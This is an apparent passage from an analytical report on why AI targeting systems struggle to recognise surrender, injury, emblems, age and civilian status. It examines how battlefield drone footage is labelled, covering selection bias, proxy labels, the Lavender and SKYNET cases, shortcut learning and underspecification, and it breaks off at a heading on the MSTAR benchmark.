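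In *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems*, Nardacci (2026) argues that failing to give a system the capacity to recognize surrender may deserve legal scrutiny if that capacity is achievable. Nardacci founded the Human Flag Association, which campaigns on the subject, and his working paper contains no measurements. One of his tests for achievability is whether annotated surrender data from realistic environments are available. He describes a hypothetical case in which software classifies a man with raised hands as "still present in threat zone" because it has no category for surrender. An operator who relies on that output gets no warning that the man may be protected.

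### Wounds and incapacity

Under Article 41, a wounded soldier is hors de combat only if the wound leaves him unable to defend himself. A soldier with a broken leg may still be able to shoot, while one with no visible injury may be unconscious from internal bleeding.

The DARPA Triage Challenge provides some evidence about how well machines can assess injuries from a distance. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the competition from 2023 to 2026 for medical purposes. According to the rules for the final, the main goal was to better capture injury signatures for triage, which means sorting casualties by urgency (DARPA, 2026). Teams sent drones and ground robots into staged disasters to find and assess casualties.

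DARPA's *Systems Competition* describes the round of September 2025. Its two courses represented a crashed C-130 transport aircraft and a night ambush, with conditions that included darkness, smoke and rubble. The systems had to work autonomously, and each run lasted less than half an hour. For every casualty, a system filed a report that earned points as follows:

| Item in the report | Right | Wrong |
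|---|---|---|
| Location | 5 | 0 |
| Severe bleeding, present or absent | 4 | −2 |
| Respiratory distress, present or absent | 4 | −2 |
| Heart rate, within 5 beats per minute | 1 | 0 |
| Breathing rate, within 3 breaths per minute | 1 | 0 |
| Condition of head, torso, arms and legs | 1 each | −1 each |
| Eyes, speech and movement | 2 each | −2 each |

A perfect first report was worth 25 points, and teams could earn more for speed and for noticing later changes. The allowed answers for physical injuries and alertness included "Not Testable", which covered cases that nobody could assess.

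DART, a team led by the research organization Battelle, came first with 728 points. RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, had 630 and Coordinated Robotics had 546. The other six teams scored between 483 and 0. The leaderboard gives no maximum total and no accuracy rate for individual injuries, so these scores cannot be turned into percentages. A positive score also does not prove skill, because a system that guessed at random whether a casualty was bleeding severely would gain 4 points half the time and lose 2 the other half, averaging a gain of 1 point.

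DART scored 536 in one run and 192 in the next, where three teams beat it, while UAS-DTU rose from 109 to 278. There were only two runs, but success in one staged emergency was a poor guide to success in the next.

RoboScout took first place in the November 2026 final of DARPA's triage competition, in scenarios with actors, manikins and trained medics, as Herschbach (2026) reports in *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…*. Medics working with RoboScout's machines found all the casualties, while medics without robots found about half, according to UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. The result is impressive for finding people, but it does not measure fully autonomous assessment, because the team controlled its machines by hand for almost 40 per cent of each run.

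The organizers had unusually good labels because they had assigned the injuries themselves. The actors wore ordinary fitness monitors to record their heart and breathing rates, according to Tech Briefs' *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions*. But the data are less realistic, because an actor with a painted wound normally has a healthy person's pulse and skin colour. The programme's manager said that the teams trained their models mainly in simulated conditions and so still need to check them on real trauma patients.

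*When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous, Send in…* (Tucker, 2026) describes a rehearsal in which two drones and three four-legged robots had ten minutes among about two dozen casualties before the medics went in. The ground robots got close enough to estimate heart rate from tiny changes in the colour of a person's face, but they did not roll casualties over to look for blood, as a medic would. A weapon approaching an enemy position would rarely have as much time or as good a view.

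Incapacity itself was not one of the scored items. The items for eyes, speech and movement come closest, but an unresponsive soldier may be unconscious, dead or pretending. This ambiguity affects labels. Hinck and colleagues reproduce eight drone images of soldiers from YouTube and describe five as showing "wounded or dead persons" and three as showing soldiers in hiding. The first description covers both people an attack could still kill and people already dead. The soldiers in hiding may also lie still, but Article 41 does not protect them. Reliable labels would require someone to reach and examine the person, which drone crews can seldom do.

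### Protective emblems

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal are easier to recognize because they have fixed shapes designed to be seen. Developers can also photograph or print as many examples as they like. Examples of torn, dirty, partly hidden or misused emblems are harder to collect. Some sensors cannot detect an ordinary emblem. A painted red cross may not show up on a thermal camera, for example, if the red and white areas have the same temperature.

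Hinck and colleagues therefore propose an emblem that several kinds of sensor could read. A hospital would transmit a radar signal, which an approaching weapon would use to calculate the hospital's position. The weapon would look up that position in a database of protected sites and then send a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital. If the tag replied, the weapon would break off its attack. If the weapon could not reach the database, a person might have to decide. Many existing weapons would need new sensors, and the tags' range varies from a few metres to about two kilometres.

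An electronic emblem also needs protection against forgery. Hinck and colleagues suggest digital certificates like those that websites use, with a neutral authority such as the ICRC to issue and revoke them. A standard certificate takes up one to two kilobytes and would have to be made smaller to fit on a simple radio tag, which holds about one. Certificates would not stop an enemy from jamming the signal, or an attacker from switching off the recognition software and blaming a fault. The proposal is still a design, with no published trials.

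The ICRC is developing a digital emblem to mark the computers and networks of medical services and aid organizations as protected. The emblem is meant for cyber operations and would not by itself make a hospital visible to a drone. Information about a protected site does not guarantee its safety either. Hinck and colleagues mention the hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which was attacked in 2015 even though its coordinates had been shared beforehand.

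A recognized emblem is a strong reason not to attack, but most protected people never carry one, so a missing emblem is no reason to attack. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by the British non-profit Article 36, applies the attacker's duty of verification to all protected people. If 20 of a town's 1,000 civilians are medical workers wearing an emblem, software that recognizes every emblem would spare those 20 but provide no information about the other 980.

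Sparrow raises the same problem with surrender beacons, devices that troops would switch on to signal their surrender to autonomous weapons. Beacons might work for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. Irregular fighters are unlikely to have them, and regular soldiers may lose or break theirs. If a missing signal counted as a refusal to surrender, anyone without a working beacon could not surrender to an autonomous weapon.

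Hinck and colleagues also consider the opposite rule, in which every portable weapon would carry a radio tag and anyone without a tag would count as protected, so errors would tend to spare people. But manufacturers would have to tag all new weapons, armies would have to refit all old ones, and fighters would have a strong reason to remove the tags. A tag would also identify the rifle rather than its owner's status, so a soldier who had just thrown his rifle down might still appear armed.

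### Weapons in people's hands

Sparrow suggests that a machine might identify enemy troops by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This would find many soldiers, but also armed civilians and a soldier who had dropped his weapon at his feet.

Before a machine can use a firearm as a proxy for being a fighter, it has to tell firearms from other objects. Sjaardema and colleagues list experiments on distinguishing a person pointing a rifle from one using an axe, and on recognizing what people carry. The results depend on the choice of objects. An observer who guesses between a rifle and an axe is right half the time, while one who guesses among ten objects is right a tenth of the time. The TTP metric corrects for this, but only if the number of possible answers is known. People in a war zone may be carrying anything, including tools,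 pipes, crutches and camera tripods.

A 2003 test suggests how much identifying a tank depends on distinctive details. Researchers showed observers 12 tanks without fuel drums, raised radars and other giveaway features. Observers needed 7.5 line pairs in visible light and 11.5 in infrared to identify the tanks half the time, compared with Johnson's 6.4. Thermal images lack details such as paint colour, which may partly explain the higher infrared figure. A rifle under a coat or in line with a man's body shows far fewer details than a tank.

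Pictures of people with rifles are plentiful, but many were taken from the ground and show soldiers posing or training. Aerial footage of civilians with objects that look like rifles is much less common, and its labels are hard to confirm. Once the person has walked away, an annotator usually has only the same few pixels that the software must classify.

### Age

Age does not determine whether a person is a civilian, since teenagers sometimes fight and most adults are civilians. A small child, however, is very strong evidence that civilians are present, which attackers must take into account.

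From the air, the main clue to a person's age is size. A boy of 12 is typically about 150 centimetres tall and a man about 175. At the resolution that gives 13 pixels across a man's body, the 25-centimetre difference is about six pixels, and at Johnson's level for detection it is one pixel. Both figures assume that the boy and the man are standing upright and seen from the side. A camera directly overhead does not show height, and a crouching adult can look as small as a child. Higher resolution would not separate a tall boy of 15 from a short man of 20, because they can be the same height.

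There appear to be no public measurements of how accurately people or software judge age from aerial video. Human judgement is not a safe basis for age labels, as members of the US team watching the same drone video before the 2010 Uruzgan strike in Afghanistan disagreed about whether it showed children. A reliable label would need a date of birth or the word of someone who knew the person. Investigators sometimes establish ages after a strike, as they did for the seven children killed in Kabul, but this produces few examples, all from strikes that were investigated.

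## How battlefield recordings receive their labels

A wound, a rifle or a raised hand appears in a training set only if somebody filmed it, kept the recording and labelled it. The largest publicly known collections of such recordings come from the war in Ukraine, where drones film much of the fighting and both governments now let companies train software on the footage.

### From the drone to the dataset

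Most of the people who film are drone crews, who record as a by-product of looking for targets, directing artillery or steering explosive drones into a target. DroneXL (2026) describes an archive of strikes, surveillance and evasion, in which drivers swerve and soldiers leap from trenches or throw things at the approaching drone. OCHI, a separate Ukrainian system with about two million hours of video, began as a way to show the military the feeds of all nearby crews on one screen. The group that runs it later realized that the video could train AI, according to Gizmodo's *Ukraine Is Using Millions of Hours of Drone Footage to Train AI*.

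The Ukrainian defence ministry's own collection, Avengers, began with a group of volunteers in 2022. CSIS, a Washington think tank, recounts its history in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on interviews with dozens of officials and manufacturers. The volunteers first gathered video from fixed cameras along main roads to track Russian columns. When the Russian army withdrew from northern Ukraine, the columns disappeared, and the footage and the models trained on it became much less useful. The team then turned to drone video, where the same tank may fill the picture or cover a few pixels.

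Today much of this video streams live through DELTA, the ministry's battle-management system. Several operators can watch one stream and log what they see, such as a tank's position, a destroyed vehicle or an artillery strike. Software ranks the streams by how much is happening in them, so a reconnaissance flight over nearly empty fields gets low priority. Quiet footage may still enter the dataset later, but events that nobody logged are harder to find.

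To turn video into training examples for object detection (finding and naming things in a picture), an annotator draws a rectangle around each object of interest and picks a category for it. The ministry had too few people for this, so volunteers and private teams helped, following written standards from the Avengers team. CSIS says these standards cover, among other things, resolution, season and metadata, which describe the conditions of the picture rather than the legal status of the people in it.

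*Z-FPV-v1*, a small public dataset, documents one way to label recordings. It contains images of "waiter" drones, which sit on the ground until a target comes past. Its makers took footage reposted on social media and drew rectangles by hand in a few key frames. Tracking software then carried the rectangles across the frames in between, and the makers reviewed and corrected the results. This method saves a lot of labour. However, if an annotator misjudges an object in a key frame, the software copies the mistake into the surrounding frames, and a reviewer looking at the same images may well make the same misjudgement.

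The Avengers team checks models against a separate validation set that shares no content with the training data. CSIS gives the example of a particular Russian tank, which appears in the set in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind an anti-drone net. This is a sensible check on whether software recognizes a disguised tank. However, people also label the validation set from images, so it has the same gaps as the training data about a person's status.

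On 12 March 2026, defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced that allies could use Ukraine's battlefield data to train drone software (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, 2026). He spoke of "millions of annotated images collected during tens of thousands of combat flights" (quoted in The Decoder, *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models*). Britain became the first foreign government to join the platform, now called Avengers Labs, under an agreement of 24 August. Thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors supply it with data, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*.

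In September the British defence ministry invited proposals from companies, up to 12 of which will get access to the data. One of the uses it seeks is for autonomous systems to detect, classify and prioritize objects, according to the ministry's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*. A defence source told Janes that Britain was considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions". The same labels could therefore end up in both autonomous and decision-support systems.

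Companies train their models inside a protected environment and cannot download the underlying data. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, adds that Ukraine anonymizes the data and delays its release to avoid endangering troops who are still fighting. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Permits Partners to Develop AI Based on Its Own Data* describes similar restrictions for the platform announced in March. These precautions are reasonable in wartime, but they prevent independent researchers from sampling frames to estimate the label error rate, the share of labels that are wrong.

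### What the published categories cover

Ukraine's platform contains 5 million annotated frames, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence announcement *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The ministry lists tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones. The British Ministry of Defence gives the same categories and counts more than 6 million detected objects. Neither list includes civilians, medical personnel, or wounded or surrendering soldiers. Both are short lists from public announcements, and the platform may have finer categories that the governments have not published.

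The "infantry" category has the most serious legal gap. An annotator could apply it to a soldier who is firing, one who is asleep and one who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands. The law permits attacking the first two but not the third. ThePrint reports that Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told reporters that AI models learn to recognize targets from shapes and colours, and the surrendering soldier has the same helmet and uniform as the others.

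The Ukrainian ministry describes two common uses for the models. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch. In the other, an unmanned system enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". If that logic includes an attack, the machine is an autonomous weapon system, and a category such as "infantry" becomes part of its target profile. The ministry also claims that software trained on the data detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets. It does not explain how it counted the targets or give a figure for how often the software marks something that is not a target.

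A second collection is on sale in the United States. Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company that labels data for the US government, announced in June 2026 that it was offering more than 500,000 hours of drone video from Ukraine. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) reports that the chief executive said the labels cover aerial object detection, vehicle classification and ground activity. "Ground activity" might include digging, loading, fleeing or surrendering, but the article doesn't list specific activities. The company calls the labels validated. Its chief executive did not disclose where the footage came from.

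The sizes of the two collections are hard to compare. At 30 frames a second, half a million hours of video contain 54 billion frames, while 5 million frames would fill only about 46 hours. People cannot have drawn rectangles by hand in 54 billion frames, so either software did much of the marking or most frames have no individual marks. The error rate depends a good deal on which is true.

Russia's defence ministry announced a comparable service in October 2026. Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), a Russian state media report, repeats the ministry's statement, and there appears to be no independent account. The report mentions processed video from first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, and from other drones with rotors or fixed wings. The ministry claims that more than 40 organizations have joined.

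| Collection | Stated size | Published categories | Published information on marking and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avengers Labs, Ukraine | 5 million frames | Tanks, artillery, air defence, infantry, aerial targets | Volunteers and private teams worked to written standards; separate validation set |
| Enabled Intelligence, United States | Over 500,000 hours | Aerial objects, vehicle types, ground activity | The company says it has validated the labels |
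| Russian Ministry of Defence | None given | None | The ministry calls the video processed |

Some open academic datasets have a category for people who are not soldiers. *A Multi-Class UAV Military Object Detection Dataset* (Shatnawi, 2026) contains 7,985 images with four categories: tank, drone, soldier and people. It has 3,240 "soldier" labels and 4,492 "people" labels. The "people" category would also include fighters in everyday clothes, so it is not the same as "civilians".

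Many people in battlefield footage probably have no mark. An annotator may leave a person unmarked because the person looked like a civilian, the annotator was unsure, the instructions had no suitable category, or the annotator overlooked the person. In every case, the finished dataset contains only an area without a rectangle. Training normally treats such areas as background and adjusts the software to report nothing there. An unmarked person is therefore not a verified civilian, and a buyer could not determine how many civilians a dataset contains by counting the unmarked people.

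### Selection: footage follows attention

Drone crews point their cameras at what they expect to matter. In an invented example, 1,000 lorries pass through a district in a week, and 50 of them carry troops or ammunition. Crews follow the 60 lorries that look most suspicious, and 40 of these turn out to be military. Military lorries therefore make up 5 per cent of the lorries in the district but 67 per cent of those in the archive. Even if every label is correct, the archive lacks the 930 civilian and 10 military lorries that crews did not follow.

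The 20 civilian lorries in the archive are valuable because crews might confuse them with military traffic. But they are few, and they reflect what the crews find suspicious. If crews tend to follow lorries covered with tarpaulins, the archive will have plenty of civilian lorries with tarpaulins but hardly any civilian water tankers.

Front lines also differ from the places where many attacks on irregular fighters occur. A large share of residents have fled the most dangerous parts of eastern Ukraine, so footage from there shows fewer farmers, shoppers and schoolchildren than footage of an inhabited town would. Enabled Intelligence's chief executive told DefenseScoop that the recordings cover every weather condition and terrain type, but even if they do, that does not make up for the shortage of civilians.

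A related difficulty is that crews often learn the truth only about the cases in which they acted. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) analysed this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant offends on bail only if the judge releases him, because a jailed defendant has no such outcome to record. Judges also react to things that are not in the file, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom, so the released defendants are not representative of those jailed.

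Investigators may examine a site after an air strike, as they did in Kabul in 2021. But if a crew decides not to fire at a man with a shovel, usually nobody asks him what he was doing. The recording of him then has no outcome, although he might have been the kind of civilian needed in a classifier's training data. Adding more strike videos to the archive does not supply these missing outcomes.

### Outcomes: what a hit establishes

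A video of a strike seems to have an advantage as a source of labels, because the explosion shows that the weapon reached something. Ukraine checks such videos on a large scale under a scheme called Army of Drones Bonus, in which units earn points for hits and exchange them for equipment. The BBC's Paul Adams reported in July 2025 that units submit video of their hits and analysts in Kyiv examine it before awarding points. A destroyed tank was worth 40 points and a damaged one 20.

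The analysts must establish what the drone struck, how badly it damaged the target and which unit should get credit. Video is good evidence for all of these when the target is a tank. When the target is a man on foot, video may confirm that the drone killed him without showing whether he was trying to surrender before the recording began. Public descriptions of the scheme do not mention a check on lawfulness. Units may well face such checks elsewhere in the military, but points alone are not evidence that a strike was checked.

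The scheme probably also affects which targets crews film. In November 2025 the Guardian reported that the reward for killing an infantryman had doubled from 6 points to 12. If crews respond to such a change, they will hunt and film more infantry, and the mix of targets in the archive will change with the point values.

An official counting rule can cause more error than bad video. In *Secret "Kill List" Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* (2012), Jo Becker and Scott Shane of the New York Times cited several administration officials who said that the US method of counting civilian deaths from drone strikes in effect treated all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless explicit intelligence after their deaths proved them innocent. The US government disputed this. The statement published with the Director of National Intelligence's 2016 casualty figures said that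 officials did not deem all military-age males near a target to be combatants.

Whatever the actual practice was, the rule that Becker and Shane describe would produce very poor labels. Suppose a strike kills ten men, six fighters and four farmers, and nobody reaches the site to ask about the farmers. All ten receive the label "combatant", so 40 per cent of the labels are wrong. A classifier that marked every adult man as a combatant would match every label from this strike and others like it.

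The rule also reverses the presumption of civilian status, because it labels people "combatant" when their status is in doubt. A government might have administrative reasons for a simple count, but a dataset builder who reuses the count may not know which entries are based on evidence and which on the rule.

### Disagreement: one video, several accounts

On 21 February 2010, a US Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for several hours. Analysts in Florida watched the same video and sent their observations to the crew. David Cloud reconstructed the morning's events from transcripts and interviews in *Anatomy of an Afghan war tragedy* (Los Angeles Times, 2011).

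The analysts reported at least one child near a vehicle. Members of the crew doubted it, and one complained that the analysts were quick to call out children but not rifles. The description later changed from children to an adolescent, and the crew agreed that a boy of twelve or thirteen with a weapon would be just as dangerous. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles. The US counted 15 or 16 men dead, and a woman and three children among the wounded. Elders from the victims' villages counted 23 dead, including boys aged three and four.

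These observers were trained, could talk to each other and had hours to watch, but they still disagreed about the age of the people in the vehicles. Americans and Afghans never agreed on the number of dead. The crew also had an attack in mind, while the analysts' task was to describe the video. Such expectations can also affect an annotator who labels the clip months later, particularly one who knows that it ends in a strike.

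Dataset builders often measure disagreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that allows for the agreement two people would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned the same number of each label at random. A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

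Suppose two annotators look at 1,000 people in aerial video, and each marks 100 of them as children. They agree on 60 children and 860 adults, so their raw agreement is 92 per cent. But they would agree on 82 per cent by chance, because both call most people adults. κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. The annotators agree on fewer than half of the 140 people whom at least one of them marked as a child.

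Most datasets store a single label for each object. If the builder resolves the 80 disputed cases by asking a third annotator, the dataset records each person as "child" or "adult", and later users can't see that annotators disagreed. If someone had turned the Uruzgan video into training data using the last description, the label would have been "adolescent".

High agreement between annotators does not guarantee that their labels are correct. Three annotators who see the same blurred shape and have read the same instructions may all label a crutch as a rifle. Kappa measures how consistently annotators label an image, so it can be high even when they are all wrong about whether someone belongs to an armed group, which the image seldom shows.

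### Age of the record

A label that describes what a frame shows can stay correct indefinitely. A tank filmed in 2023 is still a tank in the picture, even if the vehicle has since been scrapped. But a label for a place, vehicle or person can become outdated, for example when soldiers move out of a building labelled "barracks".

The United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, killing three Chinese citizens. The planners meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply agency. George Tenet, then Director of Central Intelligence, told a congressional committee that July that an officer had used an unsuitable method to locate the agency and had identified the embassy's building instead. The military then checked the target against databases of protected sites. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the databases still lacked its new location, so the checks did not reveal the error.

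In Belgrade, the check that should have caught the first mistake failed because the record it relied on was outdated. A weapon that consults a stored list of protected sites or enemy positions would also depend on that list being current.

Ukraine keeps adding new material to its dataset, and CSIS reports that recognition software needs such updates as the enemy changes its camouflage. New frames keep the software up to date on how things look, but they do not show whether civilians are living again in a house that troops occupied last spring. Because Ukraine releases its data after a delay, a list of occupied houses would be unreliable, although a picture of a tank would be just as useful.

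### Proxies for membership

Sex and age are crude proxies for membership of an armed group. Consider a hypothetical town of 10,000 people with 250 fighters, all of them among its 2,500 men aged 15 to 49. The category "military-age man" includes all the fighters but also 2,250 civilians, so nine in ten of the men it covers are civilians. The category helps rule people out, since a small girl is almost certainly not a fighter, but it gives little reason to attack any particular man.

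In 2015 The Intercept published slides from the US National Security Agency about SKYNET, a program that searched Pakistani phone data for al-Qaeda couriers. The program used records of where people travelled, whom they contacted and how often they changed SIM cards. It gave one of its highest scores to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, who denied belonging to al-Qaeda. A reporter who interviews militants has to call them and travel to them, so the reporter's phone records look much like a courier's.

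Grothoff and Porup (2016), in an Ars Technica article on SKYNET, pointed out that the program's developers had only seven known couriers to use as labelled examples. The developers trained the program on six of them and tested whether it could find the seventh among 100,000 people picked at random from the phone records. They used these people as examples of innocent people, although nobody had investigated them. Assuming they were innocent is probably harmless for most of them, since couriers are very rare, but it is the same assumption as treating an unmarked person in a video as a civilian. It is not publicly known whether anybody used SKYNET's output to choose targets for strikes.

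Contact and movement also reflect ordinary social ties. Relatives phone a fighter, neighbours use the same roads, and a shopkeeper may serve many members of a militia. In a war, civilians also change address when their homes are destroyed and change phones when they lose them. Such changes may be informative in a quiet year but nearly worthless during a bombardment.

### Lavender

The most detailed public account of a system built on such proxies is Yuval Abraham's (2024) *"Lavender": The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, published by +972 Magazine and based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the article, Lavender was a decision-support system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. It gave people there a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and officers then decided on attacks.

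The developers gave the software information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it searched the rest of the population for people with similar features, such as membership of a chat group with a known militant or frequent changes of phone or address. At its peak, the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If so, those workers were mislabelled.

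Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was male, because the armed groups' fighters are men. That check catches women whom the software has marked by mistake, but not male ambulance drivers or men who share a fighter's name.

The claim that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate comes from a manual check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. According to Abraham's sources, the military then approved much wider use of the lists. A random sample of 400 would put the result within about 3 percentage points of the true rate, so sample size is not the main weakness.

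The weakness lies in the standard of comparison. The staff compared the system's output with their own judgement about affiliation, and the account does not explain what evidence they had for it. Affiliation is also broader than the legal test. Hamas ran a government as well as an armed wing, and Melzer counts only people with a continuous combat function as members of an armed group. If a share q of the affiliated people had no such function, the share of marked people who were members in the legal sense would be

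0.9 × (1 − q)

If q is 20 per cent, an invented figure, the result is 72 per cent. Some governments define membership more broadly than Melzer does, which would make q smaller. Civil defence workers with no part in the armed wing would be civilians under either definition. The 90 per cent figure also excludes fighters the system failed to mark, because the sample contained only people on the list.

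The Israeli military rejected the account in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions. Outsiders cannot check either version because the system and its records are secret. The six officers agree on many details, which gives their account some weight, but they spoke anonymously and the sample they describe has never been published.

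### Bias by sex, age and origin

The proxies above mostly affect particular groups, especially young men in areas where an armed group operates, whereas random labelling mistakes affect everyone to some extent. Blanchard and Bruun, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examine this as a form of bias in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They define bias as systematically skewed performance that leads a system to treat people differently without justification, depending on characteristics such as race, gender and class. They trace it to prejudices in society, developers' choices and the way people use a finished system.

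In another SIPRI report, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, Bruun and Bo (2025) argue that bias can interfere with distinguishing civilians from fighters, weighing expected civilian harm, and taking precautions. If software for estimating how many civilians are in a building regularly counts young men as fighters, the estimate of civilian harm will be too low, and an attack may seem proportionate when it is not. This can happen even if the intended target is lawful.

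The SIPRI papers are mainly conceptual, and measurements of bias in targeting systems do not seem to be public. The best-known measurements come from civilian software. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classified people in portraits as male or female. They misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. In one widely used collection of face images, about 80 per cent of the people had lighter skin, and in another about 86 per cent did.

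Drone video rarely shows a face well enough for the same error to occur, but systems trained on it also tend to make more mistakes about groups that are scarce in the data. The Ukrainian recordings mostly show soldiers of two armies on one country's roads and fields. The British defence ministry wants proposals that suit both Ukrainian and British requirements, but British forces operate in many other places. Footage from the Donbas would hardly ever show a herdsman with a rifle and a long robe, or a family moving house on a motorcycle.

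## What a model learns when labels and intended properties differ

If every fighter in a training set carries a rifle and no one else does, a classifier can get every example right by marking anyone with a rifle as a fighter. Its developers could not tell from the perfect score whether it had learned to recognize fighters or rifles. The difference would appear only when the classifier was used on someone like a herdsman with a rifle or an unarmed fighter.

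### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose developers have labelled recordings of fighters and civilians in which every fighter carries a rifle and no civilian does. The rules "mark fighters" and "mark armed people" then give the same answer for every recording, although they would give different answers for unarmed fighters and armed civilians, who do not appear in the data.

| Person | In the training data | "Mark fighters" | "Mark armed people" |
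|---|---|---|---|
| Armed fighter | Yes | Marked | Marked |
| Unarmed civilian | Yes | Not marked | Not marked |
| Armed shepherd | No | Not marked | Marked |
| Unarmed scout for the fighters | No | Marked | Not marked |

The loss that training minimizes depends only on the classifier's scores and the labels. If two rules r and s give the same score for every training example, so that r(xᵢ) = s(xᵢ) for each i, then

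(1/n) × Σ loss( r(xᵢ), yᵢ ) = (1/n) × Σ loss( s(xᵢ), yᵢ )

The calculation therefore gives no reason to favour either rule. Another 10,000 recordings of armed fighters and unarmed civilians would change the result for both rules by the same amount. Testing on held-back recordings cannot distinguish the rules either, because those recordings show the same two kinds of people.

A model is more likely to learn "armed" than "fighter", because no sensor records whether someone is a fighter. The model can only combine things that sensors measure, such as a rifle, clothing, movement and surroundings, and a visible rifle may be the simplest of these.

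Adding training examples excludes some wrong rules but leaves others. Developers could add armed shepherds with the correct label, which would rule out "armed" as the rule for identifying fighters. But if all the new shepherds are standing among sheep, "armed, with no sheep nearby" also fits every example. A model that learned this rule would classify an armed shepherd walking home without his flock as a fighter.

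Devitt (2020), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, retells a real case of an unarmed scout from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. A little Afghan girl herding goats circled Scharre's sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not target her, although Devitt notes that an autonomous weapon might legally have done so. Software that detected rifles would not have targeted her either, but only because she had no gun. An annotator would have to decide whether her label should follow the law or the soldiers' restraint.

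The labels can also be wrong. If annotators identified fighters by whether they carried a rifle, they mislabelled any armed shepherds in the data as fighters. A classifier that marks every armed person as a fighter then matches every label, and one that correctly distinguishes armed shepherds from fighters scores worse in both training and testing.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

A rule like "armed" is a shortcut, because it relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the intended property. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) used the term to group failures that researchers had mostly studied separately. The paper includes a simple example in which the training pictures always showed stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners.

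A small neural network easily sorted new pictures in which shape and position were linked as they had been in training. When the researchers broke that link, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original arrangement, since the moons were smaller. Tests with that arrangement therefore cannot show whether a network uses shape, position or size. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have learned the position rule. The rule a network learns can therefore depend on its design as well as on the data.

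The same thing happened with software for detecting pneumonia in X-rays. It worked well on scans from the hospitals that supplied its training data but badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token in the image, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common among patients at some hospitals than at others.

According to Geirhos and colleagues, larger datasets do not solve this by themselves because they usually contain systematic biases too. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes a similar tendency for networks to learn easy features instead of those that make up the object, a problem that persists when the collected images have similar backgrounds.

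*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if repeating it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on held-back data. These classifiers may still behave differently elsewhere.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. Two copies typically disagreed on about 25 per cent of ordinary photographs,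 but on 51 per cent of photographs that showed the same kinds of objects in varied settings.

The same team trained ten copies of a program that looks for diabetic eye disease. The copies' scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. The comparison used only 287 images, but it matters to anyone who plans to change a sensor after testing.

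D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the wrong rule gives the best score. In an example of the second case, a skin cancer program relied on ink marks doctors drew around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so any model trained to match their labels as closely as possible would use it.

If the training data contains no armed shepherds, several copies of a classifier may disagree about them, which would at least warn the developers. If annotators have labelled armed shepherds "fighter", every copy that learns the labels accurately will make the same mistake.

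### The MSTAR benchmark

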